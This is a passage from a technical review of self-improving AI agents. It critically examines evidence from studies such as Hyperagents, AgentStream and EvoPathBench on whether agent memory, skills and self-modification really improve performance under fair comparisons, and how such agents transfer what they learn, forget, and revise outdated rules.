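The system changes only the harness and leaves the language model's weights fixed. Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it added better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step in which the agent reviews its own work. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% when tested with o3-mini. The starting agent had only two tools, so it had plenty of room to improve.

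Zhang and colleagues assume that a better programmer is also better at improving its own program. To test this, they compared the full system with a version in which the original agent writes every modification. The full system did better in the same number of rounds, which suggests that its later agents were better at modifying agents as well as at programming. But an individual agent with a high score may still produce weak descendants. According to Ren and colleagues, a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. A real system can only estimate this measure, but *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing its true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

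### Hyperagents and a direct test of learning

An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, but this doesn't hold for other tasks. Getting better at judging research papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure, written by people for programming tasks, to decide what to change.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that fixed procedure. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, so $U$ is fully inside $S$. People still set the tests and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

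Over 100 rounds, hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences accepted research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Their meta agents also developed tools that nobody had specified. One meta agent wrote code to record scores across generations and calculate the trend. Another kept notes on its experiments. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

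To measure whether a meta agent $M$ had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues define

$$\text{imp@}k(M) = J(A_{\text{best}}) - J(A_0)$$

$M$ starts with a task agent, $A_0$, and produces up to $k$ new ones. $A_{\text{best}}$ is the one with the best validation score, and $J$ is an agent's score on held-out test tasks. $M$ can't change during the test, so the result measures $M$'s ability at that moment.

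They then moved hyperagents from papers and robots to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each condition had 50 rounds and five runs:

| Carried over from earlier training | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

This experiment comes closest in this section to the clean test. The runs in the "meta agent" and "nothing" rows start from the same task agent, last the same number of rounds, and use a kind of task new to both meta agents, so only the improver differs. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to papers and robots showed no such benefit when moved to grading.

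But the size of the gain is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't grade mathematics. A large part of the 0.62 may come from fixing the format, which a person could do in a few minutes. The original meta agent usually failed to fix it in 50 rounds, so the trained meta agent had learned something useful. But the experiment doesn't show how much better the trained one would be at improving an agent that already works.

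A longer run suggests that the advantage is mostly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier training reached 0.640 and those without reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 200 rounds do not include the 100 rounds of earlier training. In another test, a hyperagent started from a human-designed grading program and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

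### Letting a strong model choose the procedure

All of these systems use the model inside a search procedure that people designed. Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, ask whether a strong model still needs one. In their method, Open-Ended Optimization, people set the goal, the budget, the data the model may see and the final test. Within those limits, the model chooses how to improve a skill. At each step it can inspect evidence, run the agent on some tasks, rewrite any part of the skill, go back to an earlier version or stop.

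Open-Ended Optimization, which gave GPT-5.5 this freedom, was compared with two fixed procedures that also used GPT-5.5: SkillOpt, which makes small gated edits, and GEPA, which keeps a pool of candidates. The skills were for an agent running on either GPT-5.5 or the small Qwen3.5-4B. Open-Ended Optimization won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 points. Its margins ranged widely. On mathematics questions with GPT-5.5 as the agent, it scored 68.5%, compared with 50.0% for SkillOpt and 40.3% for GEPA, but one of its other wins over GEPA came down to a single question out of 1,400. Each score comes from one run, so the small wins could easily go the other way in a repeat.

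Open-Ended Optimization drew on more than what GPT-5.5 already knew. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the skill once, without seeing any attempts, the result did worse than the full method in all four cases that Xue and Yang tried, and on mathematics it did worse than the original skill. In the full method, the agent under test typically used about a third of the tokens that SkillOpt's budget allowed for it. GPT-5.5's own thinking did not use fewer tokens, and in three of eight settings it slightly exceeded SkillOpt's budget for that part.

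The result reversed with weaker models in charge. Here Qwen3.5-4B was always the agent, and only the model that revised the skill changed:

| Model revising the skill | Mathematics, free | Mathematics, SkillOpt | Search questions, free | Search questions, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | no valid action | 55.7% | no valid action | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
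| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The smallest model couldn't produce a single valid command by itself. With SkillOpt's fixed steps, it produced a finished skill, though that skill was slightly worse than the original on search questions. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.5 added 16.1 and 7.1 points to the free method but only 2.4 and 0.6 to SkillOpt. A fixed procedure helps a weak model that plans poorly, but limits what a strong model can do.

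In terms of the two loops, GPT-5.5 is a better $\phi$ than Qwen3.5-27B, but its developers made it better. Open-Ended Optimization starts each skill with an empty history, so when GPT-5.5 begins improving its tenth skill, it has no memory of its work on the first nine. It could keep notes on which methods had worked, as the hyperagents did. An experiment could give one copy of GPT-5.5 those notes and another copy none, and have both improve skills for new kinds of work on the same budget.

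## Does experience improve performance under fair comparison?

Suppose finance accepts 60% of the expense agent's reports at the first attempt in January and 72% in March. The agent's notes may have helped, but the March reports may also have been easier, or the agent may have spent twice as many tokens on each one. Each control in a study removes an explanation of this kind:

| Control | What it rules out |
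|---|---|
| Run the same agent without memory on the same tasks | Easier tasks, a stronger model or better tools |
| Give the agent without memory the same number of tokens or steps | A gain that comes from extra computation |
| Let the agent without memory retry, with the same feedback | A gain that simple persistence would also bring |
| Remove the notes or skills from a trained agent at test time | Crediting the notes with what training did |
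| Repeat the run with the tasks in other orders | A convenient order |
| Test on held-out tasks | Stored answers |

The first control works only if nothing else changes. *SkillOS* (2026) describes a careful version, in which every agent has the same frozen model, tasks, retrieval budget and sampling settings. Its description of the agent without memory as a lower bound is too optimistic, because memory often makes agents worse. A weaker version of the control can mislead. In one case study in *RSIAgent* (2026), an agent scored 0.40 without memory and 0.80 with it, but the paper notes that these runs were selected, not matched by random seed. The agent with memory had also practised on the target task.

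Testing an agent without its learned state is most important when training has also changed the model. In the OPD-Evolver experiments, for example, memory accounted for only about half of the improvement.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on held-out tasks separately. It predicts smaller gains on them than on the tasks that supplied its tips. On one set of the latter, task completion rose by 12.3 points. A stream of tasks offers a similar test if later tasks aren't near copies of earlier ones.

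### Retries and knowing which attempt worked

Learning uses computation that a plain agent could spend on trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would solve 84% of tasks within two attempts. In practice, extra attempts help less, because an agent that misreads a task once will often misread it again. In Song and colleagues' tests on WebArena, GPT-5.6 succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks within eight attempts, whereas eight independent attempts would have brought it close to 100%.

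*MemRL* (2026) uses pass@k for two procedures. In one, a checker picks the best of the $k$ attempts. In the other, researchers count a task as solved if any attempt passed. Only the first gives users an answer they can use. With the second, someone who receives eight versions of an expense report, one of them correct, still has to find the correct one. Choosing at random would give GPT-5.6 the same 64.3% it gets with a single attempt, but with eight times as many attempts. Having a model choose would make the score depend on how well that model judges.

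Retries are therefore a fair baseline when the agent gets a usable signal while it is still working on the task. If the finance system rejects a bad report immediately, a plain agent can correct it and resubmit, and an agent with a notes file has to do better than that plain agent. If an auditor finds the errors three months later, the agent can learn from the audit but couldn't have used it to choose among attempts. The score within eight tries is then only an upper bound, which the agent would reach if it always picked its best attempt. Failed attempts must also be harmless, as they are when an agent reruns a program but not when it emails a customer.

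Retrying uses extra tokens on every task, while a lesson can be reused. Suppose writing and testing the expense agent's notes takes 2 million tokens, and reading them adds 5,000 tokens per report. A plain agent needs an average of 25,000 extra tokens per report to reach the same pass rate by retrying. The notes therefore save 20,000 tokens per report, and it takes 100 reports to recover the 2 million tokens used to create them. A benchmark with only a few dozen similar tasks may end before that point.

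### More steps instead of memory

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compared a plain web agent with agents that used Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank or Agent Skill Induction, which turns successful trajectories into Python functions. The plain agent had none of these modules but could take 15 steps per task, while the others could take 10. A simple rule also deleted duplicate text from the plain agent's view of each page.

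The main test covered 655 tasks on four WebArena sites, with three runs for each model. This table gives the average success rate, with the tokens per task in brackets, including those used by the modules:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (74K) | 32.7% (90K) | 42.1% (96K) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99K) | 27.0% (89K) | 38.0% (115K) |
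| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107K) | 29.0% (100K) | 40.2% (126K) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83K) | 24.6% (81K) | 37.0% (102K) |

Across 36 comparisons, one for each combination of site, model and module, the plain agent won 35 and tied one. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks tested only with Qwen, the plain agent tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6% and used 9% fewer tokens.

The extra steps explain only part of this. With Gemini and a limit of 10 steps, the plain agent averaged 41.4% even without the rule that shortens pages, level with Agent Skill Induction and about two points above the other two methods. Hajimiri and colleagues also gave the modules 15 steps on three of the sites, using Qwen. Agent Skill Induction averaged 47.4% there, the same as the plain agent with 15 steps, but used 146,000 tokens per task instead of 93,000. So these modules had little or no evolution gain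 to begin with, and the budget comparison made them look worse. The comparison with ReasoningBank is less controlled because it ran in its own code, with different prompts and more random sampling.

Much of the cost comes from reading the stored experience. On the shopping site, writing and retrieving workflows took about 6,000 tokens per task. The agent itself used 64,500 tokens, compared with 48,000 for a plain agent with the same step limit, because the workflows stay in the prompt at every step. Using a cheaper model to write the lessons wouldn't remove this part of the cost.

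Bad entries explain some of the poor results. In the shopping tasks, about half of the attempts from which Agent Workflow Memory extracted workflows had failed, but the judge had missed the failure. Agent Skill Induction tests each function before storing it, but a broken function can still pass. With GPT-5.4-mini on the shopping site, 72% of new functions failed at the first call. In more than half of those cases, the agent recovered by clicking through the page itself, so the test passed and the broken function entered the library. Another stored function filled in refund requests with the complaint "It broke after just three days of use", whatever the customer's reason.

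The budgets match only roughly, because token use varies between tasks and among the three modules, and a limit on steps doesn't fix the number of tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used slightly more tokens on average than Agent Workflow Memory and 11% more than ReasoningBank. The token counts also don't account for the discounts providers often give on repeated input. These problems are too small to reverse the Gemini and Qwen results, where the plain agent was both cheaper and better. But the study covers only agents that learn during the test. A company that builds a library once and uses it for a year would spread the cost over far more tasks. WebArena's tasks are also largely self-contained, so memory can help less.

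Song and colleagues repeated this control with four models, giving the plain agent 50 steps and the agents with memory 30. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank again scored below the plain agent on WebArena with every model, even though both received the correct answers while building their memories. Hippo beat the plain agent by 4.5 to 7.8 points. This suggests the earlier result reflects those particular methods, not a limit on memory in general. But Hippo makes eight attempts at each task to build its memory, and the plain agent's 20 extra steps don't compensate for that.

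### Raw records instead of lessons

An agent can also reuse its experience without writing any lessons, by searching its old trajectories and pasting the closest ones into the prompt. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, use this kind of search to measure whether processing the records adds anything. Some tasks succeed with processed memory but fail with raw records, and the share of such tasks is the memory benefit. The share where the reverse happens is the memory tax. The net value is the difference:

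$$\text{net value} = \text{benefit} - \text{tax} = \text{score}_{\text{memory}} - \text{score}_{\text{raw}}$$

A raw record keeps details that a lesson may leave out, though the agent has to read far more text to find them.

Most of the experiments tested recall of facts from long conversations. They compared eleven memory systems with a plain search that could run twice, on three benchmarks and with three models. The memory systems did better in only 9 of 99 comparisons. Recall tests favour raw records, however, because the answer to a question about what someone said is often in a single passage.

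A smaller experiment tests learning from experience more directly. Agents using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gathered experience on training tasks, and He and colleagues then froze the memory and tested it on separate tasks. Besides ReasoningBank and G-Memory, they tried Mem^p, which stores step-by-step workflows, and SkillPro, which keeps a pool of skills:

| Benchmark | No memory | Raw records | ReasoningBank | Mem^p | G-Memory | SkillPro |
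|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (chores) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 47.0 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| AppWorld (apps) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 |

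He and colleagues point out that processed memory can beat raw records on web tasks. On WebShop, it did so because raw records hurt performance so much, and the agent with no memory beat every alternative. Processed memory is worth building only if it beats both raw records and no memory, which it did in only 4 of the 24 cases. Two of those were on ALFWorld, where its lead over raw records was three points or less. The clearest success was G-Memory on τ²-Bench, but that test has only 100 tasks, so much of its nine-point lead over raw records could be luck.

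Agents given raw records of past experience outperformed agents without memory on four of the six benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.9 points. On these tasks, past experience seems to help with new problems even when no lessons have been drawn from it. But the experiment did not give both agents the same token budget. On ALFWorld, the agent used 76,000 tokens per task without memory and 235,000 with raw records. On BigCodeBench, it used 600 without memory and 5,200 with raw records, so the agent without memory could have written eight programs with the same number of tokens. The benefit of doing so would depend on whether it had tests for choosing among them.

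Wei and colleagues reached a similar result with stronger models. An agent that just retrieved similar past attempts beat several more elaborate memory systems, including Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet. They also built ReMem, an agent that can stop during a task to reorganise its memory. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed 92% of ALFWorld's chores. That is 74 points above their weakest baseline, but 41 points above a standard agent that reasons before it acts and has no memory of lessons. ReMem's extra thinking may account for some of those 41 points.

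Its gains were larger on benchmarks with similar tasks. The correlation between task similarity and gain was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude. For example, it gained more on ALFWorld, where the chores are much alike, than on graduate-level science questions, which have little in common.

### The order of the tasks

When an agent learns as it works, its performance depends on the order of its tasks. An early mistake can produce a bad lesson, which can cause more failures and more bad lessons. An agent without memory carries no lessons from one task to the next, so task order shouldn't affect it.

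Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, with GPT-5-mini in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They told the model that writes the lessons whether each attempt had actually succeeded, so errors in judging success can't explain the results. With WebArena's tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate over three runs by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$). When they shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

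The usual task order puts easier tasks first. On some sites, the plain agent solved about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of the later ones. An agent given tasks in this order can collect sound lessons before it reaches the hard ones. A company can't arrange its work this way, because employees don't submit the simple expense reports first.

The results of Wei and colleagues don't fit this explanation. On ALFWorld and a set of simulated science experiments, ReMem averaged 77% when tasks went from easy to hard and 81% in the reverse order. Perhaps lessons from hard tasks are more useful when the agent can solve enough of them to learn something. Researchers can't assume that any order is neutral, so they need to try several.

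Learning also made scores vary more between repeated runs. Ye and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without memory in 24 cases, and memory increased it in 17. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

Some of the bad lessons came from missing information about the environment. The model that wrote them wasn't told the agent could use only a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces the agent couldn't reach. A clearer description of the environment and more detailed feedback recovered 31% of the performance the agent had lost in the shuffled runs.

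### AgentStream: five methods on three kinds of stream

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It covers five methods: ACE, A-Mem, ReasoningBank, AutoSkill (which extracts and revises skills) and "Harness" (which updates the system prompt, skills and memory together). It tested them with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which span everyday apps, function calls, web research, expert exam questions, software repairs and customer service. The agents never saw the correct answers and had to judge their own work.

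Yan and colleagues arranged the tasks in three ways. In isolated streams, the agent starts with an empty memory for each benchmark. In the sequential stream, it works through the six benchmarks one after another and keeps its memory throughout. In the interleaved stream, it gets all 300 tasks mixed together. They ran every combination of model and method with three task orders, which makes 45 runs for each kind of stream:

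| Stream | Runs above the agent without memory | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 34 of 45 | +1.37 points |
| Sequential | 28 of 45 | +0.75 points |
| Interleaved | 28 of 45 | +0.90 points |

ACE and Harness, which put what they learn directly into the prompt, did better in isolated streams, where all tasks come from one benchmark, than in the interleaved stream, which mixes benchmarks. ACE gained 2.28 points in isolated streams and lost 1.26 points in the interleaved stream. With Claude, its list of lessons grew to 1,251 entries in the interleaved stream, so an agent repairing software also has to read advice about refunds and exam questions. In an isolated stream, most of the list is relevant to the task.

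The other three methods retrieve only the closest entries, which filters out most advice from other kinds of tasks. All three had their highest average gain in the interleaved stream, with A-Mem gaining 2.22 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that varied tasks also help these methods form more general lessons, but they don't test that idea separately. Filtering could explain why interleaving does these methods little harm, but not why they would gain most from it.

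The evidence for this pattern is moderate. ACE did better in isolated streams in 7 of 9 pairs of runs, and ReasoningBank and AutoSkill each did better in the interleaved stream in 7 of 9. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in nine tosses about 9% of the time. A-Mem doesn't fit the pattern well, because its average was higher in the interleaved stream but it did better in isolated streams in 5 of 9 pairs.

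### Is a gain of 1.37 points real?

A gain of 1.37 points is about four extra tasks out of 300. The 45 runs aren't independent, because all fifteen isolated runs with a given model are compared with the same score without memory. Yan and colleagues apparently ran each baseline once, since that score is identical for all three task orders and has no error range. If a baseline run was unlucky, all fifteen runs compared with it look better than they should. Independent coin tosses would give 34 or more positive results out of 45 less than once in a thousand times, but that probability overstates the evidence for a gain when the runs share baselines.

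Hajimiri and colleagues' repeated runs allow a rough estimate of this error. For a task with success probability $p$, the chance that three runs don't all agree is

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

which is three times the variance of a single run. Their plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash had mixed results on 11.8% of the shopping tasks, so the variance per task is about 0.039. If AgentStream's tasks are similar, one baseline run over 300 tasks has a standard error of

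$$\sqrt{\frac{0.039}{300}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points. Averaging over three models reduces this to about 0.7 points, and adding the variation between task orders brings it to about 0.8. The gain of 1.37 points is then about 1.7 standard errors from zero. It may well be real, but the experiment can't establish it, and this estimate covers only repeated runs on the same 300 tasks. With other tasks, the uncertainty would be larger.

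Some of AgentStream's benchmarks are probably noisier than this. With GPT-5.4 and A-Mem, the customer-service score in isolated streams was 12%, 54% and 84% for the three task orders. The 72-point gap between the lowest and highest scores can alone move the average over six benchmarks by 12 points.

The gains are also concentrated in a few benchmarks. In isolated streams, almost 80% of Gemini's gain came from web research, where its single baseline run solved 17 of 50 tasks. Almost 90% of Claude's gain came from customer service, where its baseline solved 40 of 50. Without those two benchmarks, Gemini's average gain would fall from 2.7 to 0.7 points and Claude's from 1.8 to 0.3. Memory may help with those tasks, or those baseline runs may have scored unusually low. Running the baselines twice more would have been an easy way to check.

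AgentStream has no equal-budget control either, though one might have favoured memory here. With Gemini, ReasoningBank cut the cost per task to 64% of the plain agent's because the agent needed fewer steps. With GPT-5.4, A-Mem cost 5.8 times as much as the plain agent. Both figures come from a single set of runs, but they show that memory doesn't always raise the cost.

### Which models gain from experience

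Averaged over the three kinds of stream, memory lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.6 points, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.4 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 1.2. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score without memory. Yan and colleagues argue that a mid-strength model gains the most, because a weak model fails often and draws poor lessons from its failures, while a strong one has less left to learn.

These numbers only weakly support the explanation, though it is reasonable. With one baseline run per model, the difference between Gemini and Claude is smaller than its likely error, and so is GPT-5.4's loss. Yan and colleagues also caution that their ranking of the models may not hold in other setups. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved one of 50 exam questions and Gemini solved 26, a gap that seems too large to reflect ability alone.

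Wei and colleagues, however, report that smaller models benefited most, and Ye and colleagues found that gains shrink as agents improve. ReasoningBank reported that adding memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%, but GPT-5-mini in a newer harness reached 55.3% on the same number of tasks without memory. The newer agent could apparently already do some of what the older one had to learn.

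Hippo's gains were similar across models. On WebArena, it added 8.7 points to both Claude Haiku 4.5's starting score of 33.8% and GPT-5.6's of 64.2%. Because GPT-5.6 started with fewer failures, the same gain removed 24% of them, compared with 13% of Haiku's. On software repairs, Hippo added between 7.0 and 8.1 points for all four models. A strong model can therefore still learn from experience, at least with Hippo's method.

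The form in which a model receives its experience also matters. *S3Gym* (2026) had models play seven games repeatedly and learn from either the raw history of earlier games or a summary of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best chess results with raw history, and GPT-5.5 had the best with summaries. In Minesweeper, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat its first score with summaries but never with raw history. A test that uses only one form could therefore rate the same model as a good or bad learner depending on the form.

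## Transfer, forgetting and outdated rules

An agent's average score can rise while it gets worse at something it used to do well. Suppose that in March, finance accepts 90% of the expense agent's hotel bills and 50% of its taxi receipts at the first attempt. The agent works mostly on taxi receipts that spring, and by June finance accepts 70% of its hotel bills and 80% of its taxi receipts. The average of the two rates has risen from 70% to 75%, but finance now rejects hotel bills three times as often.

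In July, finance changes its rules so that breakfast belongs under lodging. The lesson "Split breakfast from lodging" worked for months, but now it causes rejections. The agent has to drop that lesson but keep what it knows about conference dinners.

Separate measurements can reveal these changes. Let $J(S, D)$ be the average score of an agent with state $S$ on a set of held-out tasks $D$. Transfer is the improvement, after $n$ updates, on tasks that differ from those the agent learned from:

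$$\text{transfer} = J(S_n, D_{\text{different}}) - J(S_0, D_{\text{different}})$$

Retention concerns tasks that the agent had already learned by update $m$. The agent attempts such tasks again after learning other things:

$$\text{retention} = J(S_n, D_{\text{old}}) - J(S_m, D_{\text{old}}), \qquad m < n$$

A negative value means the agent has forgotten something. For the hotel bills, it is −20 points. Rule revision is the improvement under a new rule, starting from the last state before the agent saw any evidence of the change, $S_c$:

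$$\text{revision} = J(S_n, D_{\text{changed}}) - J(S_c, D_{\text{changed}})$$

Keeping old lessons can conflict with correcting them. An agent that rewrites its notes after each rejection adapts quickly, but it may discard good lessons when only a typing error caused the rejection. If it never edits its notes, it keeps every lesson, including the wrong ones.

### EvoPathBench: a test after every update

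*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark for transfer, forgetting and outdated rules. Its agents trade an asset in a simulated market based on records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and synthetic data with similar patterns. An episode has 24 steps, and the agent can place orders at three of them. Its score is its return, minus one percentage point for each trading rule it breaks and minus twice any fall in wealth beyond the permitted limit.

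There are six kinds of market. In some, prices follow a trend or drift back towards an underlying value. Others have high trading costs, sudden jumps, prices that react strongly to orders, or strict risk limits. The benchmark arranges episodes into 1,800 streams of five, with 600 streams of each type:

- In accumulation streams, all five episodes come from one kind of market. These test transfer.
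- In interference streams, two episodes from one kind of market come before three from other kinds. These test retention.
- In reversal streams, three episodes follow one rule and the last two follow the opposite rule. These test revision.

The agent can update its memory or skills after each episode, but the model's weights stay fixed. The harness freezes a copy of the agent's state before the first update and after each of the five updates, and tests each copy on held-out episodes. A baseline agent goes through the same streams but stores nothing.

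Lin and colleagues tested nine methods, using the models Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. "Context" puts recent episodes in the prompt unprocessed, and Reflection stores a lesson from each episode. Single-evidence memory makes a rule from one episode, while consolidated memory waits until two episodes support the same rule. The other five methods revise skills. In this table, gains and revision are relative to the baseline, and all scores appear to be in percentage points:

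| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on changed tasks | Runs with a retention loss | Average loss in worst 10% of runs | Revision after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 23.6% | 7.5 | 0 |
| Context | 0.54 | −0.06 | 14.8% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Reflection | 0.17 | 0.16 | 15.7% | 4.9 | −0.33 |
| Single-evidence memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | 15.7% | 5.2 | 0.72 |
| Consolidated memory | −0.04 | 0.06 | 16.7% | 5.5 | −0.18 |
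| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 20.8% | 12.7 | 0.41 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 21.3% | 5.8 | 0.28 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 10.6% | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 13.4% | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 24.1% | 5.4 | 0.62 |

Seven methods beat the baseline on similar tasks, but four of them did worse than the baseline on changed tasks, where the market information had a different format or the agent faced different opponents. SkillOpt and SkillGrad had the largest reversals. But removing SkillOpt's skill at test time hardly changed its average held-out score. The skill's benefits and harms may have cancelled out, or some of the differences may be noise.

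SkillBoost gained the most on both sets, though its gain on changed tasks was only a third as large. Lin and colleagues created SkillBoost, so they probably knew how to use it well. SkillBoost used 121 million tokens, compared with the baseline's 34 million, and no control had an equal budget.

A method that transfers well on average can still produce a skill that doesn't. Lin and colleagues ran one finished SkillBoost skill 50 times on a similar episode and 50 times on a changed one. It beat the baseline in 43 runs on the similar episode but lost to it in 48 runs on the changed one.

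One published stream shows how an agent can misread its own history. The agent with recent episodes in its prompt repeatedly tried to sell part of its holdings in a rising market. Its minimum prices were slightly too high after trading costs, so none of its orders went through in any of the five episodes. By the third episode, it was citing earlier successful sales to justify a new one. It had made a small profit each time by holding the asset, but it attributed the profit to sales that never happened. On the same stream, SkillGrad wrote a skill that told the agent to check after every order whether its holdings had changed.

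### Forgetting and revision in the trading streams

Retention losses occurred in only 10.6% to 24.1% of runs, depending on the method, but some were large. SkillOpt had losses in fewer runs than the baseline, but its worst 10% of runs lost an average of 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the baseline's worst 10%.

The baseline has no memory to lose, so its losses must come from variation between runs. The formula for loss in EvoPathBench also counts drops and ignores improvements:

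$$L = \max(0,\; Y_2 - Y_5)$$

where $Y_2$ and $Y_5$ are the scores on the same episode after updates two and five. An agent whose score merely fluctuates will therefore have a positive average loss. Eight of the nine methods had a smaller average loss than the baseline, perhaps because written advice makes an agent act more consistently. Only SkillOpt's was larger, at 1.45 points against 0.93. The benchmark therefore provides evidence of harmful forgetting in one method, and much weaker evidence that self-evolving agents forget in general.

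No method revised outdated rules reliably. Single-evidence memory gained the most after two updates, but most of that gain was recovery, since it started 0.63 points below the baseline and ended only 0.09 above it. SkillBoost improved after one episode under the new rule, then lost more than half of that improvement after the next. None of the revision effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

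This failure may be partly due to how little evidence the agents had. They saw three episodes under the old rule and two under the new one, in a noisy market, and nobody told them that the rule had changed. Keeping the old rule for a while could be sensible. The expense agent has an easier job, because finance gives a reason when it rejects a report.

### Choosing the right update

Lin and colleagues also studied how well a generic skill updater chooses between candidate versions of a skill. After each decision, they tested the current skill and every candidate on held-out episodes to see which version the updater should have saved.

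Increasing the number of candidates from one to four raised the best candidate's gain by 0.50 points. The gap between the best candidate and the version the updater saved also widened by 0.16 points. The saved skills did 0.19 points better on similar tasks and 1.46 points worse on changed ones. The updater had more good options but tended to choose those that suited familiar conditions.

They also compared open acceptance with safeguards that require an improvement on past cases and limit how many of those cases may get worse:

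| Result | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0% | 16.5% |
| Saved updates that helped on held-out tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between validation and held-out results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, mainly because the updater saved far fewer updates. They didn't make its validation any better at predicting held-out results. With the safeguards, the updater's skills still scored 0.37 points higher on similar tasks and 1.42 points higher on changed ones.

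After a rule change, the same caution can block the right update. In one reversal stream, SkillBoost tested its candidates on three tasks under the old rule and one under the new rule. One candidate gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost an average of 2.9 on the old ones. Another gained 5.3 points on the old tasks but lost 8.9 on the new one. SkillBoost rejected both because it requires that fewer than 25% of tasks get worse, which rules out even one loss in four. Choosing by average score would have been worse, because the second candidate had the higher average despite failing under the new rule. SkillBoost needed a way to identify which of its old tests were out of date.

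All of these results come from a trading simulation, where luck has a large effect on scores. With only five updates per stream, the benchmark can't show what happens when an agent's memory fills up over months. The results also depend heavily on the order of the episodes. In a separate test, reversing the order of the same five episodes moved SkillOpt from 5.6 points above the baseline to 3.9 below it. Lin and colleagues argue that their design would work in other fields, but they haven't tested it there.

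### How an agent with fixed weights can forget

Catastrophic forgetting, as in the SEAL experiments, happens in a model's weights. But an agent also depends on its prompts, skills and memory, and updates can damage those too. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call the resulting decline capability erosion. They describe three ways it can happen without any change to the weights:

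- An update rewrites the agent's workflow, the prompts and steps it follows on every task. In their tests, a model revised a customer-service workflow to handle complex requests and kept adding checks. The checks helped to catch errors in long tasks, but they could also reject a valid action that looked slightly unusual and end a simple request early.
- A skill library with limited space deletes the skills the agent uses least. An agent learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory. While it practised number theory, it used its geometry skills less often, and the harness deleted some of them.
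- New memories push old ones out of storage or out of the search results, as can also happen when a memory keeps growing.

Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution, adds a penalty for disturbing whatever earlier tasks depended on:

$$\min_S \; L_{\text{new}}(S) + \lambda\,\Omega(S, S_{\text{old}})$$

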